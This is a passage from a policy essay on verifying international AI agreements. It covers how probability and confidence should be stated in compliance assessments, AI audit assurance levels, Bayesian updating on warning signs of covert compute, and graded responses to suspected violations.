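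This wording makes clear whether a conclusion covers only declared material or the whole country. An AI agreement would also need this distinction between correctness and completeness. But "no indication" leaves out how likely inspectors were to find one. The clean finding on Iraq in November 1990 was accurate about declared material, and its wording would have been the same whether inspectors had a 5 or a 95 per cent chance of noticing the rest of the programme.

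The lack of a broader conclusion is also hard to interpret, because it may mean either that the IAEA has not finished a routine evaluation or that it has serious suspicions. In Iran's case the agency removed this ambiguity by warning that, until Iran helped to resolve outstanding questions, it would not be "in a position to provide assurance" that the country's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful. The warning was a statement about missing evidence and not a finding that Iran was building a bomb.

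### Violations and concerns

The State Department must report to Congress every year on whether other countries keep their arms control agreements. *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) defines a "violation" as conduct that the United States has determined to be contrary to a treaty obligation. A "compliance concern" means that officials have reason to believe a state may have broken its obligations, but factual or legal uncertainty has prevented a determination.

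The findings for 2024 show how the grades work. The department judged that North Korea has an offensive biological weapons programme and is violating the Biological Weapons Convention. It had concerns about Chinese research on toxins, and had too little information to determine whether China had eliminated an older weapons programme. The evidence did not support a finding that Burma had violated the NPT that year, but the department remained concerned about secrecy over past nuclear work.

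These findings specify the treaty, the conduct and the year, which the IAEA's summary conclusions often do not. However, a "concern" could reflect a 10 per cent or a 60 per cent chance of a violation. The department has reported concerns about China and biological weapons since 1993, and the label alone doesn't show whether the evidence has become stronger or weaker.

The "concerns" category also combines doubt about what the rules cover with doubt about what happened. Suppose an AI agreement sets a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a state used 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> to train a model and another 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> to refine it. If everyone accepts those figures, the only question is whether refinement counts towards the limit, which lawyers can settle. But if nobody knows whether the run took place, the government needs more evidence.

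The department also puts some findings only in secret annexes, so readers of the public report cannot take the absence of a finding as reassurance. The department is much less guarded about its own country, reporting that the United States complied with all its arms control obligations in 2024. American officials know far more about American conduct than about any other country's, but a rival government has no way to check how carefully they examined it.

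### Seven levels of probability

American intelligence agencies follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates their work. The directive, known as ICD 203, requires analysts who describe a likelihood in words to choose from a fixed list of terms. Each pair of terms corresponds to a range of probabilities.

| Terms | Probability |
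|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts must keep likelihood separate from analytic confidence, which is the quality of the evidence behind the likelihood estimate. A person can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but have little confidence in an estimate that a stranger has a 50% chance of lying. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Under the directive, analysts must also explain what causes the uncertainty, what new information would change the judgement, and where agencies significantly disagree.

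For compliance, the ranges are sometimes too wide. In the stay-or-leave example in the previous section, a government should leave the agreement once the probability of a covert programme passes 15 per cent. "Very unlikely" covers both 6 and 19 per cent, so a government given only that term could not know whether to stay or leave. After three clean years, the probability of a covert programme is 3.2 per cent if there is a blind spot, which counts as "almost no chance", and 0.7 per cent if there isn't, which is too low for any term on the scale.

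ICD 203 does not define confidence levels. A paper written in 2019 and released by the National Intelligence University (2024) found that most agencies used high, moderate and low, but disagreed about the criteria. All of them put the quality of sources first. Some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, or whether someone might be deceiving them. Analysts appeared to default to "moderate" in most products. A minister would therefore learn very little from an unexplained "moderate confidence" in a rival's compliance, particularly if the analysts had not considered deception.

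### Six descriptions of one tremor

A February 2026 dispute over nuclear testing shows the problem with officials and scientists having no common scale for stating confidence. On 22 June 2020, instruments recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, near China's former test site at Lop Nur. The United States accuses China of carrying out a nuclear test there, which China denies.

*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes the accusation and the response of NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO, 2026), which runs a worldwide network of sensors, issued two statements. Christopher Yeaw, a U.S. assistant secretary of state, discussed the event twice, according to RFE/RL's *New START* and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

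| Date | Speaker | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Thomas DiNanno, US under secretary of state | The United States "is aware that China has conducted nuclear explosive tests" |
| 6 February | CTBTO | The network detected no event consistent with a nuclear weapon test |
| 17 February | CTBTO | Two very small events, whose cause these data alone cannot establish with confidence |
| 17 February | Yeaw | "There is very little possibility that it is anything but an explosion" |
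| 19 February | NORSAR | It "cannot confirm or refute" the allegation |
| 23 February | Yeaw | "A probable explosion" |

On the ICD 203 scale, "probable" means 55 to 80 per cent. "Very little possibility" of anything else sounds more like 95 per cent. Yeaw used these phrases in speeches rather than in an intelligence assessment, so he may have meant the same thing both times, but his listeners could not tell whether he had become less certain in the six days between them.

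The CTBTO's second statement is more useful because it includes the limits of the organization's network, which can currently identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The two events were far below that size. The network's failure to identify a test is therefore almost no evidence that a very small one didn't happen.

That 500-tonne detection limit assumes that the explosion is not muffled. DiNanno alleged that China had muffled its tests by cavity decoupling. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences that found a cavity in rock could reduce the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40. An explosion of 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes could then look like one of 500 tonnes, if anyone could dig a large enough cavity. An AI regime would similarly have to say whether its detection limit holds when chips are split across many sites.

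### How readers understand probability words

In 1951, the CIA's Office of National Estimates judged that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who headed the office, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what the phrase meant. Kent said he had in mind odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the text with him. Their odds ranged from 80 to 20 against an attack to 80 to 20 in favour, so they had approved the phrase without agreeing on whether an attack was likely.

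The CIA later published a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, who broadly agreed on what "likely" and "probable" mean but not on what "possible" means. Officials who announce a "possible violation" are therefore using one of the least informative terms available.

A fixed list of terms helps only if readers know the probability range each term stands for. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the ICD 203 terms on 924 people. Without guidance, participants' interpretations matched the official ranges 32 per cent of the time on average. When the range appeared in brackets after the term, the figure rose to 66 per cent. Letting participants open a table of definitions or hover over the term to see its range did not help substantially, and a definition in an annex would probably do no better. The range should therefore appear in the sentence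 itself, although about a third of interpretations did not match the official ranges even with that format.

### The case against numbers

*Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes several ways to express uncertainty, including precise values, ranges and phrases. A precise value is the easiest to misuse. A government that announces a "3.2 per cent probability" of cheating seems to have measured that probability to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, but the figure depends on a prior that another honest official might set three times as high. Newspapers would repeat the number without the assumptions behind it.

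In January 1976, the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) began a trial in which two of its main product lines gave odds as percentages and confidence in sources as letters, according to the CIA. The DIA ended the trial, although the National Intelligence University notes that some later products still gave odds as percentages or chances out of ten.

Forecasting data can help show whether the extra precision is false. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, Philip Tetlock and three colleagues, used 888,328 forecasts of world events. Rounding the forecasts to the coarser categories that intelligence analysts use consistently made them less accurate, so the forecasters' finer distinctions contained real information.

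But those forecasters were answering questions that soon had clear answers, so they could learn from their mistakes. Analysts judging a rival's compliance may never find out whether they were right, so their finer distinctions may be much less informative. A sensible compromise is a whole-number estimate with a wide range, such as 3 per cent with a range from 0.3 to 12. This is precise enough to use in the stay-or-leave calculation, and readers are unlikely to mistake it for a measurement.

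### Assurance levels for AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI companies. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and look harder for deception. The table paraphrases the paper's sample conclusions. The readiness dates are forecasts made in January 2026, and the later ones assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

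| Level | Time and access | A claim the auditor could make | What the auditor could still miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually weeks; tests of one system, limited internal information | In three weeks of tests, we found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Undisclosed training runs; any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | Months; internal documents, sampled logs, staff interviews | We reproduced the company's own tests, and it followed its release procedure | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
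| AAL-3 | Years; full access to models, continuous monitoring, detailed compute records | There were no undisclosed runs above the agreed threshold | Tampered monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, unannounced visits, several independent teams | The company kept to the agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

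Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

An AAL-1 or AAL-2 audit would not help much in the reference case, because a company with a secret training run could pass it almost as easily as an honest one. A clean result would therefore have a likelihood ratio close to one for that violation, though it could still be good evidence about careless safety practices.

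AAL-3 comes closest to what the two governments want to know, because its sample conclusion is about undisclosed runs above a threshold. But Brundage and colleagues warn that a very sceptical party would not rely on it when the stakes were very high, and a rival government is likely to be that sceptical. They connect AAL-4 with arms control and describe it as "treaty-grade", but acknowledge that it appears infeasible today.

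Even an AAL-4 audit would cover only a company, and a state could run a covert programme in a military laboratory unknown to the company's auditors. The audit level describes how thoroughly auditors looked. It does not give a probability of compliance, which also depends on how likely the company was to cheat. The level is most useful as part of the explanation for analytic confidence.

### A model statement

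In the reference case, a government could combine the best features of these formats. The statement below uses the invented figures from the section on clean records. State A is the inspecting government and State B is its rival.

> We assess a 3 per cent probability that State B has been running a covert programme with at least 500,000 H100e since the agreement took effect three years ago. Depending on the starting assumptions, the figure could be from 0.3 to 12 per cent. Our confidence is low. We have good evidence from the declared sites, but the result depends mainly on our initial estimate of 10 per cent and our judgement that the regime could not detect 30 per cent of possible covert programmes. We have not been able to test either figure. We would probably miss a programme at undeclared sites if its staff and suppliers kept quiet, especially if it spread its chips over many small buildings.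 This assessment does not cover smaller programmes, programmes that began after the agreement took effect, or computing power that State B rents abroad. Our defence ministry puts the probability at 12 per cent, because it started from 30 per cent in view of State B's conduct under earlier treaties. This assessment expires in twelve months, or earlier if State B refuses a visit, if auditors cannot account for more than 1 per cent of its chips, or if better algorithms make a smaller programme dangerous.

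"The parties are in compliance" would be much shorter, but a reader could not tell whether it covered hidden clusters of any size, how hard anyone had looked, or whether the defence ministry agreed. Officials could also keep repeating it for years after the evidence was out of date. If the 3 per cent estimate is right, the statement would still be true in about 97 of 100 such cases, as far as this violation is concerned.

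The probability in the model statement depends on the dates it covers. The 3 per cent figure excludes the 2 per cent yearly chance of a new programme, discussed in the section on clean records. Adding that chance raises the probability that State B has a programme now to about 5 per cent, so a minister who wants to know whether State B is cheating today should ask for the higher figure.

No single ICD 203 term fits the range in the model statement, because the range starts below the bottom of the scale and ends within "very unlikely". The range shows how much the answer changes when officials start from different priors. It isn't a statistical confidence interval, and a different estimate of the blind spot could put the answer outside the range.

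The expiry date follows a recommendation by Brundage and colleagues that audit findings list the conditions they depend on and lapse when those conditions no longer hold. The choice of twelve months is a judgement, but algorithms improve too quickly for a much longer period.

A government has good reason to keep the details of its blind spots secret, such as which suppliers its intelligence agencies do not watch, because publishing them would tell a cheat where to hide. That is a weaker reason to hide the size of violation that the regime can detect. The CTBTO publishes its 500-tonne limit, and a state capable of hiding half a million chips could probably estimate the regime's limit for itself. Legislators and senior officials could read a full version while the public received one with fewer details, provided that both gave the same probability, range and confidence level.

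Diplomats may also worry that an honest partner would take offence at a published 3 per cent chance that it is cheating. The two governments could reduce that problem by agreeing on the format before the first inspection and publishing assessments of each other on the same day.

### Scoring judgements that nobody can check

Forecasters usually measure their accuracy with the Brier score. For a single yes-or-no question, it is (p − o)<sup>2</sup>, where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An analyst who gave a 3 per cent chance of a covert programme would score 0.0009 if there was none and 0.94 if there was one.

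Treating each clean year as proof that there was no programme would be a mistake. An analyst who always gave a probability of zero would then receive a perfect score every year until a programme was discovered, while a more careful colleague who gave 3 per cent would score slightly worse. After a discovery, the Brier score would penalise them almost equally, at 1 for the first analyst and 0.94 for the second. A logarithmic score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, would be infinite for the first and 3.5 for the second. It penalises false certainty more effectively, but it too can be calculated only when the truth is known.

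Analysts can instead forecast related events that soon have clear outcomes. They might estimate the chance that State B will delay a requested visit in the next quarter, or that more than 1 per cent of its chips will be unaccounted for in the next audit. They need many such questions, because a single forecast of a rare event reveals little about the forecaster's accuracy. The probability that none of 20 independent events will happen is 54 per cent if each has a 3 per cent chance, and 8 per cent if each has a 12 per cent chance. If none of the 20 happens, the evidence favours an analyst who said 3 per cent over one who said 12, but not conclusively.

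However, skill at forecasting delayed visits may not carry over to forecasting hidden clusters. A state with a covert programme could admit inspectors promptly to every declared site because it had nothing to hide there. An analyst who trusted that state would forecast those visits correctly and score better as a result.

Planted violations test the inspectors more directly. With the consent of both governments, a small team could disguise a harmless training run as routine work at a declared site, or remove some chips from an inventory, without telling the inspectors. Brundage and colleagues include attacks on the verification tools in AAL-4. If inspectors found 18 of 20 planted violations, their estimated detection rate would be 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 68 to 99 per cent. Analysts could receive the same case files, mixed with files from sites where nobody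 had planted anything, and estimate the probability of a violation in each case. Brier scores could then measure how close those estimates were to the known answers.

These tests measure how well people detect the violations that the testers thought of and were able to stage. Nobody will build a secret cluster of 500,000 H100e for a test, and a state would have years to prepare a deception, while a test team would have only weeks. A 90 per cent success rate at declared sites could therefore leave a blind spot as large as the one in the example. That result would improve the estimate of detection probability but provide no information about how likely State B is to cheat.

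Governments can also give the same evidence to several teams that do not consult one another. If their estimates were 1, 3 and 12 per cent, the spread would show how much the result depends on who makes the judgement. Each team should state its prior and likelihood ratio separately, so that readers can see whether the teams disagree about State B's intentions or about the inspections.

Teams that agree can still be wrong, because they may all make the same mistake or depend on the same source. In the Lop Nur case, CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no indicators of a test on that date. Satellite images are a different kind of evidence from seismic records, although a small, deeply buried explosion might leave nothing for a satellite to see. Yeaw relied on a station in Kazakhstan that belongs to the CTBTO's network, so his judgement and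 the CTBTO's rest partly on the same data. If they had agreed, a government should not have counted them as two independent confirmations.

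## What new evidence should change that confidence?

The model statement lapses early if State B refuses a visit, or if auditors find more than 1 per cent of its chips unaccounted for. Honest states also turn inspectors away and lose track of equipment, so neither event would prove that State B is cheating. To judge how much confidence to lose, State A needs to know how much more often cheating states do these things than honest ones.

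### Updating on a warning sign

Suppose a warning sign appears in half of cheating cases and a tenth of honest ones. Its likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.1, or 5. After three clean years with the 30 per cent blind spot, the odds that State B has a covert programme are about 1 to 30 (3.2 per cent). Seeing the sign multiplies those odds by 5, to about 1 to 6 (14 per cent).

Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 states with this record, about 32 would be cheating, and 16 of those would show the sign. Of the 968 honest states, 97 would show it too. So about six in seven states that show the sign are honest, even though the sign is five times as common among cheating states.

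If inspectors look for the sign and do not find it, the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.9, and the probability of cheating falls from 3.2 to 1.8 per cent. The absence of a rarer sign is weaker evidence. Finding a sign that appears in 5 per cent of cheating cases and 1 per cent of honest ones also gives a ratio of 5, but not finding it lowers the probability only to 3.1 per cent. If inspectors were already looking for the sign during the three clean years, the 3.2 per cent already accounts for its absence, so State A must not count it again.

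Two independent signs with a ratio of 5 multiply the odds by 25 and raise the probability to 45 per cent. Suppose instead that a customs officer tells two intelligence agencies the same story, and each agency sends State A a report. Once the first report exists, the second is about equally likely whether or not State B is cheating, so its ratio is close to one and the probability stays at about 14 per cent. Analysts who see only the agencies' names could easily multiply by 25 by mistake. To avoid this, they have to trace each report to the person, document or instrument it came from.

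O'Neill (1991) argued that a sign of cheating can also deserve more doubt when it comes from a better verification regime. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* was a reply to Reagan officials who wanted verification to leave as little ambiguity as possible. Suppose a regime raises an alarm for 50 per cent of cheats and 5 per cent of honest states. If State A initially sees a 30 per cent chance that State B is cheating, an alarm raises that to 81 per cent. A better regime raises an alarm for 80 per cent of cheats and 4 per cent of honest states, which doubles the likelihood ratio. But State B knows about the improvement and is less likely to risk cheating, so State A's initial estimate might now be 5 per cent, and an alarm raises it only to 51 per cent. State A is less sure what the alarm means, but it is safer because State B is less likely to cheat.

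### Five signs of cheating

The figures below are invented because nobody has a record of AI agreements to base them on. The order of the signs is more reliable than the exact ratios. Each row starts from the 3.2 per cent in the running example.

| Warning sign | Share of cheating cases | Share of honest cases | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained power use | 30% | 15% | 2 | 6% |
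| Missing chips | 60% | 20% | 3 | 9% |
| A model better than its declared computation can explain | 30% | 10% | 3 | 9% |
| A refused visit | 40% | 8% | 5 | 14% |
| A defector's unsupported claim | 10% | 2% | 5 | 14% |
| A defector whose details prove correct | 5% | 0.05% | 100 | 77% |

Unexplained power use is weak evidence of a hidden data centre because many other things use electricity. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, but so might a metal smelter or a cryptocurrency mine. Inspectors could look for a data centre's cooling equipment and heat, and check whether a supposed smelter receives any ore. Normal grid readings are not very reassuring either. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) point out that a state could put a data centre inside a power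 plant or pump its heat into a large body of water.

**Missing chips** may have broken or been recorded incorrectly. But an owner can hand over broken chips, and clerical errors should be scattered across many owners and deliveries, so a whole shipment missing from one company is more suspicious. A hidden cluster also needs other specialised data centre components, and Baker and colleagues suggest checking the records of companies that supply them. If chips disappear while somebody orders cooling equipment for an address with no declared site, an innocent explanation becomes much less likely.

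A missing batch of chips is useful evidence only after a good first inventory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, with 15.7 million traced to the companies that owned them. The count attributes some of the rest to China, and smaller known companies own others, but hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. With so many chips already unaccounted for, another missing batch is hardly evidence.

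**A model that performs better than its declared computation would suggest** may come from a secret run or from better algorithms. Kyle Chan told a US congressional committee in 2026 that China's AI industry concentrates on efficiency partly because it lacks computing power, so State A should expect some unexpectedly good models even without secret runs. Suppose State B declares a run of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the model matches one that took State A 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The sixfold gap equals about one year of algorithmic progress by one of the estimates given earlier. A fiftyfold gap would be harder to explain unless the developer had trained on a stronger model's answers. Inspectors could ask the developer to train a small model by the same method while they watched. If that model was also unusually good for its computation, better algorithms would probably be the explanation.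 A poor result would not rule them out, because some methods work only at large scale.

Daley notes that one cluster may serve both a commercial laboratory and an intelligence agency, so a state may have an honest reason to refuse a visit. If it only wants to protect the agency's secrets, it should be willing to offer an alternative, such as a visit with some screens covered or a chip count by a neutral party. The length of the delay also matters, because an hour is barely enough time to switch off a job, while two weeks is enough to empty a data hall.

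**Defectors** can provide the strongest evidence, because they may know about a site that no instrument covers. But their reports may also be false, either because they want asylum or money or because they are repeating a rumour in good faith. Wasil and colleagues recommend rewards for verified information and cite an American programme that paid $83 million to three whistleblowers who exposed the misuse of customers' funds at the bank Merrill Lynch. Rewards on that scale would attract false reports as well as true ones, so inspectors should look for details that the defector could not have read or guessed, such as the serial numbers of missing chips or the layout of a building nobody has visited. Few covert programmes would produce a defector whose details checked out, but honest states would almost never produce one, so the likelihood ratio is still very high.

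### When the regime weakens and nobody has cheated

Some developments should lower State A's confidence without being evidence about State B's conduct. They make the regime less likely to find a programme, or give State B more to gain from one.

Suppose, for example, engineers discover that distributed training has been practical for years. Programmes that State A thought it would have seen may have been invisible all along. If this raises the blind spot from 30 to 50 per cent, the same three clean years leave a 5.3 per cent probability of cheating instead of 3.2. If the method became practical only this month, the past clean years are still as strong evidence as before, but future ones will be weaker. Losing inspectors also weakens only future evidence. A budget cut that ends half of next year's visits doesn't change what inspectors learned from earlier ones.

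Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of a regime to fail as algorithms improve. Monitors on declared chips work equally well however few chips a violation needs, but a smaller hidden site is harder to find because it employs fewer people and looks like an ordinary building. They estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites only down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100e. In the earlier example of an ageing threshold, a forbidden run at first needed 29,000 H100s for 100 days. If efficiency triples every year, a cluster of under 10,000 could match that run after one year, so a site too small for satellites to find reliably could carry it out.

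New chip factories outside the tracking system are another danger. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory could not make frontier chips today, because it would be too large and complex to hide. A factory built openly, for commercial reasons, is more likely. Chan describes a Chinese effort to become self-sufficient in semiconductors. If the agreement lists only existing factories, a new one would break no rule, but State A could not count the chips it made. State A should ask to extend the tracking before production starts, and treat a refusal as a warning sign.

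The gain from cheating can also grow. Under the deterrence condition given earlier, a regime that catches 60 per cent of violations deters a state whose gain would equal its loss if caught. If a breakthrough doubles the gain, the regime needs to catch more than 67 per cent. Larsen reports a related criticism of Plan A by the researcher Tom Davidson, who calls the computing power that builds up under the agreement "dry tinder". If the agreement broke down, a state could quickly redirect it to the research the agreement had held back. A larger declared stock therefore shortens breakout time even if every chip is where it should be.

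### A model of concealment and detection

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, modelled how this kind of change could affect nuclear inspections over ten years. They scored the technology for hiding a weapons programme at 20 and the technology for finding one at 50. In their model, concealment improves smoothly with commercial technology, up to a ceiling of 120. Detection improves in steps, because governments have usually upgraded it only after a crisis. On the ordinary path, detection gains 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven.

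With P for the concealment score and D for the detection score, the chance of detecting an attempt is

0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e<sup>0.4(P − D)</sup>).

This gives 98 per cent when detection is 10 points ahead of concealment and 12 per cent when it is 10 points behind. The model assumes a 5 per cent chance each year that some state starts a secret programme. In a second version, that chance rises up to fourfold once concealment is far ahead, because more states are tempted to start one.

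The table shows the probability of at least one undetected attempt in ten years. The large early upgrades add 32 points to detection by year six.

| Concealment technology doubles every | Ordinary upgrades | Large early upgrades | Ordinary upgrades, more states tempted | Large early upgrades, more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
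| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

The risk depends almost entirely on when concealment overtakes detection. With ordinary upgrades, this happens after about six years in the slow scenario and one year in the fast one. The risk is almost zero until then, and afterwards it grows by roughly 4.5 percentage points a year if no additional states are tempted to seek a bomb. Large upgrades therefore help a great deal if they arrive in time to delay that point, but very little if concealment quickly overtakes detection anyway. In the fast scenario, Allison and Herzog would rather restrict the technology that helps proliferators or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

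Allison and Herzog present their model as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast, and its scores are judgements. The model gives inspectors only one chance to catch each attempt, but a real programme would run for years and might make a mistake later that inspectors could catch. One reported sensitivity result looks wrong. They write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent halves the risk in the fastest scenarios, but their formula implies a reduction of about 6 per cent.

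We can learn little about AI agreements from the percentages, but the general pattern probably applies to them. A regime can go from finding most violations to missing most of them within a year or two, and its inspection reports may look the same throughout. State A should therefore review its detection estimates whenever the technology changes, even if the inspectors have nothing new to report.

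### What would justify more confidence?

Confidence should rise only when the regime passes tests it could have failed. One such test could target chip attestation, in which a chip produces a signed record of its own activity that outsiders can check. A manufacturer's promise that nobody can forge the records is weak evidence, and it would be much stronger evidence if skilled attackers with plenty of time and full access to the hardware tried to forge them and failed.

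Some of this testing has begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a test site that the start-up Lucid Computing runs with racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the verification equipment, and publishes both failures and successes. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building its own pilot system to check declared work by repeating parts of it. These are the developers' accounts of their own projects, and they do not yet include results. If the government-funded team forged a record, State A would have to reconsider every earlier record from the same kind of chip.

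The planted violations described earlier would be most useful outside the declared sites. A test team could install 1,000 chips in an ordinary warehouse without telling the people who search for hidden clusters. If the searchers missed ten such sites in a row, the true detection rate for sites of that kind would probably be below 26 per cent. If they found most of the sites, State A could shrink its estimate of the blind spot, though a real violator would have more time to hide its chips.

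Intelligence that supports the inspectors' findings should raise confidence if it comes from a different source and had a good chance of detecting any cheating. Suppose an agency recruits an official in State B's chip industry who would have heard of half of all hidden programmes. If the official knows of none, the probability of cheating falls by about half.

The table compares developments that would raise or lower confidence. The last column gives the lowest level to which clean inspections could bring the probability after each development, compared with 3.2 per cent now.

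| Development | Change in State A's estimates | Lowest probability |
|---|---|---|
| State B has a much stronger motive to cheat than State A thought | Prior rises from 10 to 20% | 7.0% |
| Distributed training proves to have been practical all along | Blind spot grows from 30 to 50% | 5.3% |
| Chip attestation survives serious attacks | Blind spot shrinks to 25% | 2.7% |
| Searchers find most planted clusters at undeclared sites | Blind spot shrinks to 15% | 1.6% |
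| An independent source who would know of half of hidden programmes knows of none | Likelihood ratio of 0.5 | 1.6% |

Attestation improves the figure least because it works only on chips the inspectors already know about. It could still be worth the money if the declared sites turned out to be less secure than State A assumed.

### Governments that detect and do not act

In *After Detection – What?* (January 1961), Fred Iklé, who later headed the US arms control agency, complained that the debate about disarmament was almost entirely about how to catch violators. He argued that a high chance of detection will not deter a state that expects to discourage, get round or absorb the response. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) sets out his argument and tests it against four decades of experience.

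Iklé doubted that world opinion would punish a violator for long, because "memory is so short". He expected economic sanctions to fade too, since the injured government might care more about other policies than about punishing one violation. He divided military responses into restorative measures, which bring back the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and punitive ones, which go further. If the response is only restorative, a violator gains if it goes undetected and, if caught, is no worse off than it would have been without the agreement.

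If a violator that gets caught only faces a return to an open race, it loses nothing compared with having no agreement. If it prefers the open race anyway, no detection probability below 100 per cent will deter it. In AI, the violator may even come out ahead, because it keeps the model it trained in secret while its rival starts from the permitted limit. The size of the penalty also affects how much a state cheats. *Incentives for Cheating Given Imperfect Detection* (1998), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, found that a cheat does best by cheating on a large scale when sanctions are small and by cheating very little when they are large.

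Iklé thought that governments wanting to deter violations had to show they would accept higher defence costs and the risk of a renewed arms race. A democratic government needs public support for that, so he wanted evidence that the public would see as authoritative and impartial. Roberts describes how hard this became with the "Yellow Rain" affair of the 1980s, when the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Many friendly governments came to distrust American evidence because the United States failed to build support for the claim. Roberts adds that governments may find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join in penalties.

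Iklé's pessimism seems justified for an AI agreement between two great powers. Neither could easily force the other to comply, and both would have trade and security interests that a confrontation might damage. But a government can make its response more credible by deciding on it before it faces a particular violation and the excuses for it.

### Triggers and graded responses

Officials have reason to argue about what a possible sign of cheating means, because those who negotiated the agreement will want to save it and its opponents will want to end it. During the Cold War, Senator Malcolm Wallop complained that the debate over Soviet violations had become quibbling over technical and legal trivia and neglected the larger question of American military strength. States will have less to quibble about if they agree in advance that when one delays a visit for more than seven days, the other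 is entitled to a special inspection. State A can also invoke that rule without accusing State B of cheating.

Speed is another reason. Two governments that first have to negotiate what a discrepancy means could use up most of a 100-day run.

The triggers should be things both sides can observe, such as a delayed visit or a percentage of missing chips. States A and B will never agree on the probability that State B is cheating, but they can agree on a count. But a cheat will then know exactly how far it can go. If the limit is 1 per cent of chips a year, State B could lose 0.9 per cent every year and have 2.7 per cent missing after three. So the agreement also needs a limit on the running total.

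To decide which response should follow which trigger, State A can use a rule that follows from O'Neill's comparison of costs and benefits. Let F be the harm from responding to an honest state, and M the harm the response prevents if the state is cheating. State A should respond when the probability of cheating is above

F / (F + M).

The earlier calculation about leaving the agreement fits this rule. Leaving exposed State A to a 5 per cent risk of defeat in an open race, so F was 5 points. If State B was cheating, leaving cut the risk from 33 per cent to 5, so M was 28 and the threshold was 5/33, or 15 per cent. But that calculation compared leaving with doing nothing, and State A has other choices. Suppose prompt special inspections would cut the risk from a cheating State B to 7.5 per cent, and also suspending some of State A's own limits would cut it to 6. A needless suspension adds 1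 point of risk. Suspension then makes sense if the probability that State B is cheating is above 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40 per cent. Withdrawal adds 4 points more risk than suspension if State B is honest and removes only 1 point more if it is cheating, so it makes sense only if that probability is above 80 per cent.

| Response | Use above | Evidence that would be enough, starting from 3.2% |
|---|---|---|
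| Ask State B for an explanation by a fixed date | 5% | Unexplained power use (6%) |
| Special inspection at a place State A chooses | 10% | A refused visit (14%) |
| Suspend some of State A's own limits for a fixed period | 40% | A refused visit and an unconnected defector's claim (45%) |
| Withdraw | 80% | A defector whose details prove correct, and missing chips (91%) |

The 5 and 10 per cent figures are judgements. Asking a question has almost no downside, while a special inspection causes some friction and may expose secrets.

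The ladder depends on State B allowing the special inspection. If State B refuses, the inspection cannot reduce the risk, and State A has to compare suspending its own limits with doing nothing. Suspension then cuts the risk from 33 per cent to 6, so it makes sense if the probability that State B is cheating is above about 4 per cent. State A should therefore suspend its limits after a refusal, even though it still thinks State B is probably honest. Writing this into the agreement would give an honest state a strong reason to let the inspectors in.

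### False alarms and excuses

An honest state will produce warning signs sooner or later. If inspectors look for five independent signs, each of which appears in a tenth of honest states every year, any given honest state has a 41 per cent chance of showing at least one in a year and a 79 per cent chance over three years. A government that responded to each sign with an accusation would soon destroy the agreement. Other governments might also stop believing it when it had a stronger case, as happened to the United States after Yellow Rain.

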